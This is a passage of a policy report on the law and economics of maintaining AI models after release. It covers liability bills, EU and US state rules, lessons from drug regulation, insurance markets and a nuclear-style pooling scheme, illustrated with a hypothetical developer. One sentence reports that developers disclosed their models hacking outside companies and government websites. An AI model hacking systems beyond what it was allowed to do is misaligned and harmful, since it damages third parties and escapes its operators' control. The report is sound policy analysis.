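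Larkfield installs the patch itself for hosted models, so the case for making it liable for losses is stronger than in August and Tunca's model. Their warning applies more to copies on customers' own machines. The warning may be especially relevant to jailbreaks, because attackers often use them before the developer knows they exist.

Other models also support combining policies. Lam (2015) found that a software company liable for all losses spends too much on limiting damage after an attack and too little on preventing attacks. A minimum standard with partial liability can correct this. *The effect of liability and patch release on software security* (2011) concludes that liability's effect depends heavily on how customers' losses differ. In that model, patches that are cheap to install or develop can help regardless of how losses differ.

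### Bills in Congress

Congress had not passed a general AI liability law by early December 2026. Several proposals would change who pays for neglected upkeep.

The AI LEAD Act, introduced in the Senate in September 2025, would let people sue developers in federal court on four grounds: careless design, careless failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, and strict liability for an unreasonably dangerous defect, according to the product liability blogger Bexis (2025). Deployers could ask a court to dismiss claims against them if the developer is available and solvent, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). This would shift more of the cost to developers, though deployers could still face claims when the developer cannot pay.

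The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act* explains that the bill would apply to any suit filed after it becomes law, even if the harm happened earlier. This would give developers a reason to maintain models they have already released, which the European directive mostly does not cover.

Two other Senate proposals would create a duty of care, meaning a legal duty to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. One, the Trump America AI Act, a draft from March 2026, would override some state AI rules but let states adopt stronger protections, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). The other was still under negotiation in September. It might let the commerce secretary ask developers to prove that they are taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent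 Catastrophic Risks* (2026). A developer might then have to show its safety maintenance before anyone was hurt. This draft would also override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

After developers disclosed that their models had hacked outside companies and government websites, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a narrower bill on hacking by AI agents. Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that the bill would make both developers and operators liable. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes Hawley's plan as liability for "reckless" design or deployment. Recklessness usually means ignoring a known danger, so a developer that tested too little to discover the danger might escape liability. Paul Ohm, a law professor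 at Georgetown University, urged senators to adopt strict liability for developers instead.

In October, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The Future of Life Institute (2026), a group concerned with extreme risks from AI, has written a model bill that goes further. It would combine strict liability with a ban on forced arbitration and void contracts that make others indemnify the most advanced developers. Under this bill, Larkfield could no longer use its contract to make the bank pay when a third party sued over Larkfield's model.

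Limiting liability also has support. The Fulcrum describes a "light-touch" federal framework under which developers would not be responsible when a third party misuses their tools. That would remove Larkfield's liability for the hospital incident and most of the legal incentive to prevent such incidents. The current Congress ends in January 2027, and supporters will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

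## Laws that require upkeep after sale

A law that requires safety maintenance makes the supplier pay for the work every year, even if nothing goes wrong, whereas courts award damages only after someone has been harmed. If Larkfield bears a quarter of the harm, it would choose to spend $23.0 million a year on upkeep. A law requiring it to spend $36.9 million, the best amount for society in the earlier formula, would raise its costs by $13.9 million a year, or 1.4 percent of revenue.

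Customers would probably pay part of that. Extra screening adds to the cost of each request, so it tends to raise prices. If close competitors all face the same extra cost, prices usually rise by about the full amount, while a monopolist may absorb some of it. Extra red-teaming is a fixed cost, so at first it mostly reduces profit, but it can raise prices later if fewer companies can afford to stay in the market. If Larkfield passed on all $13.9 million, a 2-cent request would cost about 2.03 cents.

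A law that binds every developer also stops careless developers from undercutting careful ones on price. Customers then pay for protection that partly benefits non-customers, such as hospitals that criminals might attack.

### Five years of free security updates

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers software and hardware that can connect to a device or network. Its main duties begin on December 11, 2027. Manufacturers must then handle security vulnerabilities throughout a support period that reflects how long people can be expected to use the product. This period must be at least five years, unless the expected use is shorter. Buyers must be able to see the month and year when support ends, and each security update must stay available for at least ten years.

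Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, updates must be free, although a business customer can agree to other terms for a tailor-made product. Manufacturers don't have to patch everything. The European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025) give two examples. A smart-home hub that attackers could take over remotely may need an immediate patch. If a router contains faulty code that it never runs, its maker can record the fault and remove the code in the next regular release.

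Manufacturers must also keep testing. *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the law firm Orrick's summary of the Commission's July 2026 guidance, says they must check whether new threats call for new tests, because repeating the same tests at intervals is not enough. This check is close to what a red team does.

Larkfield's promise of two years of repairs for its licensed model would cost $6 million. At the same rate, five years of repairs would cost $15 million, or 1.5 percent of the revenue from the licences. Larkfield could argue that customers will replace the model within two years, but the act requires it to consider what customers reasonably expect. A hospital that planned to use its copy for five years would have a good argument for longer support.

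The manufacturer can stop patching old versions if customers get the latest one free and face no extra costs to adapt their hardware or software. Lewis Silkin, another law firm, reports that the guidance counts compulsory new hardware as an extra cost, but not the ordinary burdens of a software update. Larkfield could therefore have trouble relying on this exception if the hospital's new model needs twice as many chips.

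The act does not make manufacturers put money aside for this work. A company that is closing and can no longer comply has to warn the authorities and, as far as possible, its users. Customers would still need a bond or something similar to get their repairs.

### Reports since September 2026

The act's reporting duties began on September 11, 2026. When a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product, it must warn the authorities within 24 hours and send more detail within 72 hours. It must also send a final report within 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available. For severe security incidents, the first two deadlines are the same, but the final report is due a month after the second notice.

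These reporting duties also apply to products sold before December 2027 and continue after support ends. A company may therefore have to report an attack on an old program that it no longer has to repair. But the deadline runs from when the company becomes aware of the attack, so a company that stops monitoring will have less to report. The EU's reporting website did not initially record when companies became aware of exploited vulnerabilities, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026). Investigators will have to look for that information in the company's own records.

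### Which AI models the act reaches

Whether a developer has these duties depends on how people use its model. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that an app people install on a phone counts as a product, while a service they use only through a web browser generally does not. The act also covers software on the manufacturer's servers if the manufacturer designed it and the app needs it to perform one of its functions.

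| How people use the model | Does the act apply to the developer? |
|---|---|
| Paid copy on a hospital's own machines | Yes |
| Developer's own phone app | Yes, probably including the hosted model |
| Website used only through a browser | Generally no |
| Hosted model inside a bank's app | Generally no, but the bank must check its supplier |
| Free open-source download | Generally no, unless the developer makes money from it |

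Larkfield could be legally required to secure the model behind its phone app but not the same model on its website. The EU's separate network-security rules may still cover hosted services.

The bank in the fourth row also has duties. *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026), a March draft from the European Commission, treats another company's hosted service much like a component of the app. It suggests that the app's maker ask for security guarantees in its contract, including a promise to handle vulnerabilities. The act may therefore lead banks to demand from Larkfield the kind of promise that AI suppliers' standard terms leave out.

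The act covers cybersecurity, which is narrower than safety maintenance. A jailbreak that makes an agent send a customer's files to an attacker looks like a vulnerability, but one that gets a chatbot to write a fraudster's emails probably doesn't count as one, because nobody has broken into the product. The act defines software as "computer code", which clearly includes the program that runs a model's weights but may not include the file of weights itself. The Commission has left the overlap with the EU's AI Act to possible later guidance.

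### Monitoring high-risk systems

The AI Act requires upkeep more directly for AI systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, education and credit decisions. The company that puts such a system on the market must collect and analyse performance data for as long as people use the system. If the system stops meeting the act's requirements, the company must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. The company must normally report serious incidents within 15 days.

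Deployers will pay much of this cost. If a software company builds a hiring tool on Larkfield's model and sells it under its own name, that company has to monitor the tool. It can ask Larkfield for help but will probably have to pay for that help.

These duties were supposed to start in August 2026. National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since July 27 moved the date for stand-alone systems to December 2, 2027. Systems built into products such as medical devices have until August 2, 2028, according to Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies. The amendment also requires the Commission to publish guidance on monitoring plans, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026).

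Hiring tools already on the market by the new date will generally be exempt from the requirements unless their makers change the design significantly. Both these rules and the new Product Liability Directive give people the least protection from the oldest systems.

### The most capable general models

Separate rules cover general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of work. Developers of the most capable ones must test them against attacks, reduce what the act calls systemic risks (large-scale dangers such as help with biological weapons), and report serious incidents. New models have had to comply since August 2, 2025. A year later, the Commission gained the power to enforce these rules, including by recalling a model, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

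Developers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed all of it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of the safety chapter, and they expected it to apply to only 5 to 15 companies. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces its text.

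The chapter covers most safety maintenance. Developers promise to build safeguards that can withstand jailbreaks and to monitor each model after release. Suggested monitoring methods include bug bounties, user reports and searches of known malware. Outside evaluators get free access. If a model's risks become unacceptable, the developer must take appropriate measures, which can include restricting or recalling the model. If an incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, such as hospitals, the developer must file a first report within two days of learning that its model was involved.

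The chapter requires developers to give the people responsible for these risks enough staff, funds, information and computing power, but it sets no amount or share of revenue. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that developers also decide how much risk is acceptable, although they must choose the threshold in advance. Larkfield could therefore argue that $23 million is an appropriate budget, and the regulator would need good evidence to prove that it should be $37 million.

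Developers' duties under the chapter also shrink as their models age. A developer normally has to send the regulator an updated report every six months only for its most capable models. Monitoring, as the chapter defines it, ends when the developer stops offering the model, even though a hospital with a licensed copy may keep using it for years.

### California and New York

*California SB 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, mostly requires disclosure. Lawmakers wrote in it that they wanted more transparency and that safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care". The main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train the largest models, so they could apply to Larkfield. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. According to the law firm Fisher Phillips, they must report a critical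 safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, but the law sets no fixed testing regime.

The law does not directly require a developer to fix the fault behind an incident. But a large developer can be fined for breaking its own published framework, which must describe how the developer responds to incidents. If Larkfield has promised to patch dangerous jailbreaks within 60 days, California can enforce that promise, so Larkfield's lawyers may prefer to promise less.

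Some serious attacks may also go unreported. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. If criminals directed Larkfield's model step by step through the hospitals' computers, the attack might not qualify.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, follows California's approach but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would also have barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Lawmakers agreed to drop that ban when the governor signed the bill in December. As in California, a developer that reports a fault on time has no general duty to repair it.

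### Fines compared with the cost of upkeep

A fine encourages upkeep only if the company expects to lose more by breaking the law than by obeying it. Larkfield would spend $13.9 million more a year to reach the best level of upkeep but would lower its own expected losses from incidents by $7.5 million, so obeying would cost it a net $6.4 million a year.

| Law | Must the developer fix the fault? | Maximum fine | Maximum for Larkfield | Yearly chance of that fine needed to deter neglect |
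|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Yes, depending on the risk | €15m or 2.5% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher | $25m | 25% |
| AI Act | Yes, for high-risk systems and systemic risks | €15m or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher | $30m | 21% |
| SB 53 | Only if its own framework says so | $1m per violation | $1m | Fine too small |
| RAISE Act | Only if its own framework says so | $1m, then $3m for later violations | $1m to $3m | Fine too small |

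The American fines may still be large enough to get companies to write reports. If four employees at $60 an hour handled all of Larkfield's reports and published documents, they would cost about $480,000 a year. But the fine would be very small for a much larger company such as Anthropic, which took in $1 million about every 12 minutes in the first nine months of 2026.

In Europe, a sales ban could matter more than a fine. If a fifth of Larkfield's revenue came from the EU, a one-year ban would cost it $120 million, net of serving costs. A 5 percent yearly chance of such a ban would almost make full upkeep worthwhile. But regulators may hesitate to impose one because it would also hurt the customers who depend on the model.

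### Official estimates of compliance costs

When the European Commission proposed the Cyber Resilience Act in 2022, it estimated that compliance would cost the industry up to about €29 billion, or 2 percent of its €1,485 billion turnover. At that rate, Larkfield would pay $20 million. The estimate covered new security measures, conformity checks, documents and reports. The Commission expected companies to save €180 billion to €290 billion a year through fewer and less damaging incidents. Even if the true savings were a fifth of the lower figure, they would exceed the estimated cost, but much of the benefit would go to the victims of attacks instead of the companies paying for the work.

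In 2021, the European Commission ordered a study of what it would cost companies to comply with the AI Act. Using the standard cost model, the researchers listed the tasks a company would have to do, estimated the hours for each and multiplied them by an hourly wage. For an AI system worth €170,000, they estimated a cost of €29,277 a year, including €10,733 for accuracy and robustness and €7,764 for human oversight. The Commission's proposal put the cost much lower, at €6,000 to €7,000 for the supplier, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for checking compliance. Estimates like these differ partly because companies would do some of the work without a law.

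The study separately estimated the cost of a quality management system, the procedures a company uses to keep its products within the rules. For a company starting from nothing, a system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. That yearly cost is 1.4 percent of revenue for a start-up with €5 million in sales, but close to zero percent for a company the size of Larkfield.

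These figures are of little use for estimating the cost of maintaining a leading language model. The study came out before ChatGPT and covered the cost of staff time on a fairly small system, while Larkfield's largest upkeep cost is the computing needed to screen billions of requests.

### Lessons from drug regulation

The United States has much longer experience of making companies study their products after sale. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often requires more studies of a drug once patients are using it, because the trials that led to its approval may be too small or too short to reveal rare side effects.

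Companies also help pay for the regulator. In the 2026 fiscal year, a new drug application with clinical data cost $4.68 million, and each approved drug carried a yearly fee of about $442,000. Industry fees provide nearly half of the FDA's budget. When Congress introduced the drug fees in 1992, it reserved them for reviewing new drugs. Until 2002, the FDA could not spend them on safety after approval, and Congress did not remove the remaining time limits on that spending until 2007.

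AI regulation could use fees in the same way. The experts who led the work on the Code's safety chapter wanted the EU's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people. If each person cost €250,000 a year, ten developers could fund the unit by paying €2.5 million a year each. From the start, the fees should cover checks on old models, because the drug industry's first fees paid for the work companies most wanted done quickly.

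The FDA accepted deadlines for its drug reviews in return for industry fees. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. An AI regulator that depended on developers' fees might face similar pressure to clear new models quickly.

The required studies have often run late. Woloshin and colleagues followed 614 studies that the FDA had called for in 2009 and 2010, and reported in the same journal in 2017 that about 54 percent were complete after five to six years, while 20 percent had not started. Some delays have innocent causes, such as too few patients willing to join a trial. But a company that is already selling its drug has little reason to hurry, especially if the study might show that the drug does not work.

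The problem is clearest with accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a promising drug before proving that patients benefit. In 2022, the US health department's inspector general found 104 such approvals with unfinished confirmatory trials, 35 of them past their original completion dates. From 2018 to 2021, the public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid spent more than $18 billion on drugs whose trials were late.

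The FDA can fine a company for neglecting required safety studies, but fines in one proceeding are normally limited to a total of $1 million, or $10 million if the company persists after a warning. A company with hundreds of millions of dollars in sales from a drug may decide that delay is worth the risk of a fine. In December 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to require that the confirmatory trial for an accelerated approval be under way before the company starts selling the drug. An AI regulator could similarly make Larkfield hire its testers and reserve their computing time before release, when the company still has a billion dollars of sales to gain by agreeing.

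## Insurance and whether it pays for prevention

An insurer can also require testing before it covers a model, or charge less to a developer that tests more. A discount pays for prevention only if it exceeds the cost of the extra upkeep. Whether it does depends mostly on how much cover the developer buys and how much of the upkeep the insurer can see.

### What Larkfield would pay

Insurers start from the expected loss, which is the chance of a claim multiplied by its size. Economists call a premium fair if it equals the expected loss. In the formula used throughout this report, Larkfield's yearly chance of the hospital incident is 2 percent if it spends $23 million on upkeep and 0.5 percent if it spends $37 million.

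| Cover | Fair premium at $23m of upkeep | Fair premium at $37m of upkeep | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50m | $1m | $0.25m | $0.75m |
| $500m | $10m | $2.5m | $7.5m |
| $2,000m | $40m | $10m | $30m |

The extra upkeep would cost about $14 million a year. With $500 million of cover, it would save Larkfield less than that, so the company keeps spending $23 million, the same amount it would spend without insurance if it had only $500 million to lose. A fair premium from a fully informed insurer replaces an occasional large loss with a yearly bill, but doesn't change the incentive to take care.

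With $2,000 million of cover, the saving is twice the cost of the upkeep. But if Larkfield had only $500 million in assets, it would not choose to buy that much. Uninsured, it would pay $23 million for upkeep and expect to lose another $10 million a year. Fully insured, it would pay $37 million for upkeep and $10 million in premiums, which is $14 million more in total. The hospitals would gain an average of $30 million a year, because the insurer would pay for the $1,500 million of harm that Larkfield cannot.

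If the insurer cannot see how much Larkfield spends on upkeep, it has to charge the same premium regardless, and the discount disappears. If Larkfield then insured the full $500 million at risk, it would be better off spending nothing on upkeep. The chance of an incident would rise to 20 percent and the fair premium to $100 million, three times what it costs Larkfield to go without insurance.

Insurers usually respond by leaving the customer with part of the loss. If Larkfield had to pay the first $250 million itself, it would spend $16 million on upkeep, and the chance of an incident would be 4 percent. The fair premium for the other $250 million would be $10 million. Upkeep, the premium and Larkfield's own expected loss would total $36 million a year, only $3 million more than without insurance, but Larkfield would still do less upkeep than if it were uninsured.

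Inspection is the other remedy, and it also depends on the amount of cover. An insurer covering Larkfield for $2 billion can expect to pay $30 million a year less in claims if Larkfield does more upkeep, so it can afford a team of expert testers. An insurer providing $50 million of cover would save $750,000 a year, which might not pay for one thorough inspection.

### What insurers sold in 2026

Until recently, most business insurance policies covered AI-related losses by default because they did not mention AI. Insurers call this "silent AI". Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, compares it with the hacking losses that ordinary policies covered twenty years ago, although insurers had not priced them in. Insurers later excluded those losses and sold separate cyber policies.

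In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts the standard forms that most US liability insurers build on, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI, defined as any machine-learning system able to create content or responses. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes two narrower versions, one limited to personal and advertising injury, such as defamation, and the other to bodily injury and property damage from a company's products or finished work.

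A business with the broad exclusion would have no general liability cover if its chatbot gave a customer dangerous medical advice. Its cyber policy might still pay for leaked records, unless that policy has an exclusion too.

More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and state regulators had approved over 80 percent of such requests by April, according to CSIS. Approval allows an insurer to use an exclusion but doesn't require it to. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Jergler in July that insurers were still deciding how broad their exclusions would be. Nobody will know how common the exclusions are until businesses renew their policies.

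Some insurers have started to sell AI cover explicitly. In June 2026 CFC, a specialist insurer, wrote it into seven of its product lines. Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers (companies that insure other insurers), covers the performance of an AI tool that screens mortgage applications. It evaluated the tool first. Before offering cover, Beazley's underwriters ask structured questions about how a customer manages its AI.

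Start-ups also sell AI insurance. Armilla assesses a model and then covers losses if its performance later falls well below the level it measured. This product comes closest of all these to insuring upkeep, because a neglected model is more likely to trigger a claim. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) has written a safety and security standard for AI agents and has agents tested against it. Testudo covers businesses against lawsuits over their use of generative AI and tracks these lawsuits. Their cumulative number in the United States grew by 978 percent between 2021 and 2025.

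CSIS puts the highest limits on these specialist products at $25 million to $50 million per customer. Those limits are too low to change what Larkfield spends, since $14 million of upkeep would cut its premium on $50 million of cover by only $750,000 a year, but they may be high enough to change what a deployer does. In the earlier example, the bank's staff could read its chatbot's alerts for $250,000 a year and cut the chance of a $30 million loss by 1.5 percentage points. That would lower the fair premium on $25 million of cover by $375,000, which is more than the work costs. An insurer that checked whether anyone read the alerts could therefore get the bank to pay for that work.

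### How the largest developers are covered

Semafor reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had as much as $300 million of insurance cover for new AI risks, arranged through the broker Aon, though people disputed the figure. The full $300 million would pay for 15 percent of the harm in the hospital incident.

Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and Semafor reported that the company would pay part of it from its own funds. Anthropic's stock-market filing also disclosed rising costs for insuring its directors and officers, according to Sellers.

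The settlement was for past use of pirated books, and nobody was physically hurt. Anthropic told investors that its policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for a catastrophe (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). EconoTimes reports that Anthropic also warned in the filing that one insurer, or even the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe AI incident. Outside evidence on policy limits supports that warning.

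A company that cannot buy enough cover can set up a captive, an insurance company that it owns. Google and Microsoft have captives. OpenAI said in 2025 that it did not have one but was considering different ways to insure itself, according to *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*.

Suppose Larkfield sets up a captive with $100 million and pays it a premium of $10 million a year. If the hospital incident happens after five years, the captive has about $150 million plus interest, and Larkfield has to pay the other $350 million of the $500 million it owes. This is better than a reserve that exists only in the accounts, because some money is held in a separate company. A captive can also buy cover from reinsurers. But the premiums and losses stay within one group, so Larkfield has the same reason to take care as it would without insurance, and any inspectors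 would work for the company they inspect.

### Nine conditions for insuring a risk

Insurers often judge a new risk by nine conditions that Baruch Berliner, an insurance scholar, set out in the 1980s. The Geneva Association, an international research body for insurers, applied them to generative AI in 2025. The table shows what each condition means and how it applies to Larkfield's hospital incident.

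| Condition | What an insurer needs | The hospital incident |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses happen by chance and separately | Criminals choose when to attack and can hit many hospitals at once |
| Maximum loss | The insurer could pay for the worst case | $2,000m |
| Average loss | A typical claim is manageable | Also $2,000m |
| Frequency | There are enough claims to estimate the chance | Once in 200 years with good upkeep |
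| Information | The insurer can see how careful the customer is | Most evidence is on Larkfield's computers |
| Premium | It covers the insurer's costs and customers can afford it | $10m if fair, but much more after the cost of capital |
| Cover limits | The cover is large enough to be useful | $50m would pay 2.5 percent of the harm |
| Public policy | Cover does not encourage harmful conduct | Doubtful if Larkfield responds by testing less |
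| Law | The law allows the cover and is reasonably settled | Courts have not decided who pays for misuse |

CSIS, citing the Geneva Association, says generative AI fails three of the nine criteria for insurability: maximum loss, frequency and information. It says in one passage that five of the other six are under strain, and in another that all six are. CSIS considers the lack of information the most basic failure, because insurers cannot tell careful customers from careless ones without seeing which models they run and whether their safeguards exist.

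Rare losses make this worse because the insurer cannot learn much from its own claims. Suppose it covers ten developers like Larkfield for ten years. If each spends $37 million on upkeep, there is a 61 percent chance that none has an incident. If each spends only $23 million, the chance is still 13 percent, so a decade without claims would be weak evidence that the developers were careful.

### One model, many claims

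Insurance works by pooling risks. Suppose an insurer covers 500 banks, each with a 1 percent yearly chance of losing $20 million. It expects to pay $100 million a year. If the losses are independent, $240 million will be enough to cover a year's claims in about 998 years out of 1,000.

Now suppose all 500 banks use Larkfield's model, and the danger is a single jailbreak that works on all of them. The expected cost is still $100 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and owes $10 billion in the other. Its $240 million would cover 2.4 percent of those claims.

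An insurer that wants to be able to pay all its claims in the bad year has to hold far more capital, and investors expect a return on it. If they want 8 percent a year more than safe investments earn, $10 billion of capital costs $800 million a year, eight times the expected claims. The insurer could reduce its worst single loss to $1 billion by covering only 50 users of each of ten models. This helps less if the same jailbreak works on several models, and the small number of developers making leading models limits how widely the insurer can spread its coverage.

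In Lyons's factory example, one badly adjusted AI vision system could pass a whole run of defective products, leading to thousands of claims instead of one. CSIS compares this risk with terrorism and pandemics, and finds that no insurer has yet priced it credibly.

A shared model also has an advantage, because one patch protects everyone who uses it. If extra testing at Larkfield halved the chance of the jailbreak, an insurer covering all 500 banks would save $50 million a year on average, so it would gain by paying Larkfield $14 million for the testing. An insurer covering only 25 of the banks would save $2.5 million, so it would leave someone else to pay. Customers' insurance can therefore fund a developer's safety maintenance, but only if one insurer, or several acting together, covers a large share of those customers.

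### The evidence from cyber insurance

Researchers disagree about whether insurers would use this influence. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, base their pessimism on the results of more than twenty years of cyber insurance. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, replies that insurers can reduce harm if governments shape the market first. Trout works for AIUC, which would benefit from more AI insurance but did not pay for the research.

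Cyber insurers at first had little data for calculating risk. Companies mostly had to report only leaks of personal data, so early policies covered little else. Insurers later built up their own records, but attackers changed their methods. A wave of ransomware in 2019 and 2020 took insurers by surprise, and they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

Insurers also struggled to see how well customers protected themselves. Most relied on long questionnaires, which missed details such as how a company had configured its encryption. Brokers and customers disliked anything more intrusive, and an insurer that insisted on it could lose business to a competitor that did not. Schwarcz and Wolff report that most premiums therefore depended on a customer's revenue or industry. If Larkfield's insurer charged 1 percent of revenue, Larkfield would pay $10 million whether or not it employed a red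 team.

Trout answers that cyber insurers have recently improved. Some now scan customers' systems continuously, with help from cloud providers, and insurers broadly agree on a few compulsory protections, such as a second login step. He also thinks AI is easier to test than earlier technologies, because an insurer can cheaply attack a live model, which it could not do to a nuclear reactor.

That is a good answer for routine faults, because a red team can measure within days how often a model leaks account details, without waiting for claims. It is less convincing for the hospital incident, where the insurer has to judge whether the chance is 2 percent or 0.5 percent. Cyber insurance is a close comparison for safety maintenance because much of that work defends against attackers, even though Trout expects AI risk to involve fewer attackers than cyber risk does.

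Trout also replies that even crude premiums can reduce risk by making risky activity more expensive. The effect depends on what the premium is charged on. Larkfield's model covers its costs until revenue falls to about $17.5 million a year. A flat premium of $5 million for each model in service would raise that figure to about $26 million, so Larkfield would switch the old model off sooner. A premium of 1 percent of revenue would hardly affect the decision. Neither premium would give Larkfield a reason to test the model more while it ran.

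Both sides agree that lawyers can make it harder to learn from a cyberattack. After an attack, an insurer often supplies lawyers to manage the investigation, and they may keep its findings secret so that nobody can use them in court. The customer then learns less about what went wrong, and insurers' own records may not show which protections failed. A liability insurer also saves money when it prevents a lawsuit, even if the harm still occurs. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to pay for symbolic safeguards as well as legal help.

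Trout accepts that only a change in the law can fix this. He wants developers to disclose more about their safeguards and to be liable for certain catastrophes without proof of fault, so that insurers gain less from legal defence. His example is workers' compensation. After American law made employers clearly responsible for injuries at work in the 1910s, insurers sent in inspectors and safety engineers, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Machines and working methods also improved in those years, so it is hard to tell how much of the fall was due to insurers. Schwarcz and Wolff also favour disclosure, but they praise California's SB 53 for requiring reports instead of increasing liability.

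Older insurance history gives Trout some support. Fire insurers in eighteenth-century Philadelphia encouraged people to build in brick, which also protected the neighbours. Car insurers paid for crash-test ratings and lobbied for airbags. In each case, an insurer with many customers gained from safety work that no single customer would have funded, and the insurer of all 500 banks would gain in the same way.

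The two sides differ most on catastrophes. Schwarcz and Wolff argue that insurers will be wary because AI is concentrated in a few companies, and that cyber insurers have already responded to a similar concentration with limited cover and high deductibles. Trout argues that insurers with a lot to lose work hardest on catastrophic risks, because they cannot make them safe to insure by pooling them. By the 1970s, nuclear insurers had estimated one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation, which turned out to be roughly right, while the US government's latest report at the time estimated one per 20,000 years.

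The nuclear insurers' record is impressive, but they had large sums at stake, few customers and the right to inspect them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) sets out similar conditions for AI. Trout finds that insurance has the most potential to help prevent disasters that harm people other than a developer's customers, because customers put little pressure on the developer to prevent them. He proposes that one specialised insurer, ideally owned by the developers, cover the few largest developers for catastrophes. He does not expect such an insurer to appear without a legal mandate. In late 2026 the market had many insurers, low coverage limits and growing exclusions, which is closer to the conditions Schwarcz and Wolff describe.

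### Compulsory cover on the nuclear model

The United States has required nuclear operators to arrange cover for accidents since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Private insurers would then offer only $60 million, so the government promised another $500 million. Congress later replaced most of that promise with money from the industry, and in 2024 it extended the law to 2065.

Accident cover for large US nuclear plants now has two layers. The owner of each plant buys $500 million of insurance from American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies. If an accident costs more than that, every operator in the country has to contribute up to about $158 million for each of its reactors, plus 5 percent if needed. Operators pay this in yearly instalments of no more than about $25 million per reactor. With about 95 reactors, the two layers total roughly $16.3 billion. Operators owe nothing beyond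 that, and Congress would decide how to compensate the remaining victims.

The first layer has been enough so far. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island.

A similar scheme for AI could cover the hospital incident with far fewer companies. If Larkfield and four other developers each bought $500 million of insurance and promised up to $300 million after any member's accident, that member's insurance and the five contributions would together pay the full $2,000 million.

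The hospitals would be protected if Larkfield went bankrupt, but Larkfield would not bear the full cost of its own neglect. An incident would cost it $800 million, including what it would pay for the insured part through its premiums, and the other four would pay $1,200 million. Under the formula, Larkfield would spend about $28 million on upkeep and have a 1.25 percent chance of an incident. It would spend $37 million if a single insurer charged it a fair premium for the whole $2,000 million.

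The other members would have a reason to close that gap. If Larkfield raised its upkeep spending from $28 million to $37 million, they would save $9 million a year in expected contributions, while the net cost to Larkfield would be about $3 million. All five would therefore gain from a rule requiring each to spend $37 million, provided they could inspect one another.

Trout argues that mutuals, which are insurers owned by their customers, have the best record of combining lasting cover with real supervision, since no single customer controls the board. The nuclear industry has a mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, alongside American Nuclear Insurers. If AI developers did not form a mutual, he would consider requiring cover for catastrophes and making insurers provide it through a joint company.

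Inspections by rivals would be more awkward in AI than in nuclear power. Nuclear operators mostly sell electricity in different places and have few valuable trade secrets, while an inspector from another AI developer might learn how Larkfield trains its next model. Independent testers could carry out the inspections and give the members only the results. The pool would also be small. If one of five members went bankrupt in the same accident, the second layer would lose a fifth of its money, compared with about a hundredth if the owner of a single reactor failed.

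Trout would bar captives from meeting an insurance mandate, since a developer could otherwise comply by insuring itself. He also warns against requiring many companies to buy only a little cover. A law that made every AI company buy $25 million of insurance would create a lot of paperwork, but Larkfield's extra $14 million of upkeep would lower its premium by only $375,000.

Requiring full insurance cover would also lead developers to retire old models sooner. With $37 million of upkeep and a $10 million premium, Larkfield would need about $78 million of yearly revenue to keep its model running. Like the requirement for upkeep bonds, an insurance mandate should apply only to models that could cause harm on this scale.

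CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a federal backstop like Price-Anderson's but introduce it in stages, starting with a national database of AI incidents, because insurers need better data to price any layer of coverage well. Developers who expect taxpayers to cover the largest losses have less reason to prevent them, even if the government never pays, so the government should charge for the backstop.

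### Catastrophe bonds

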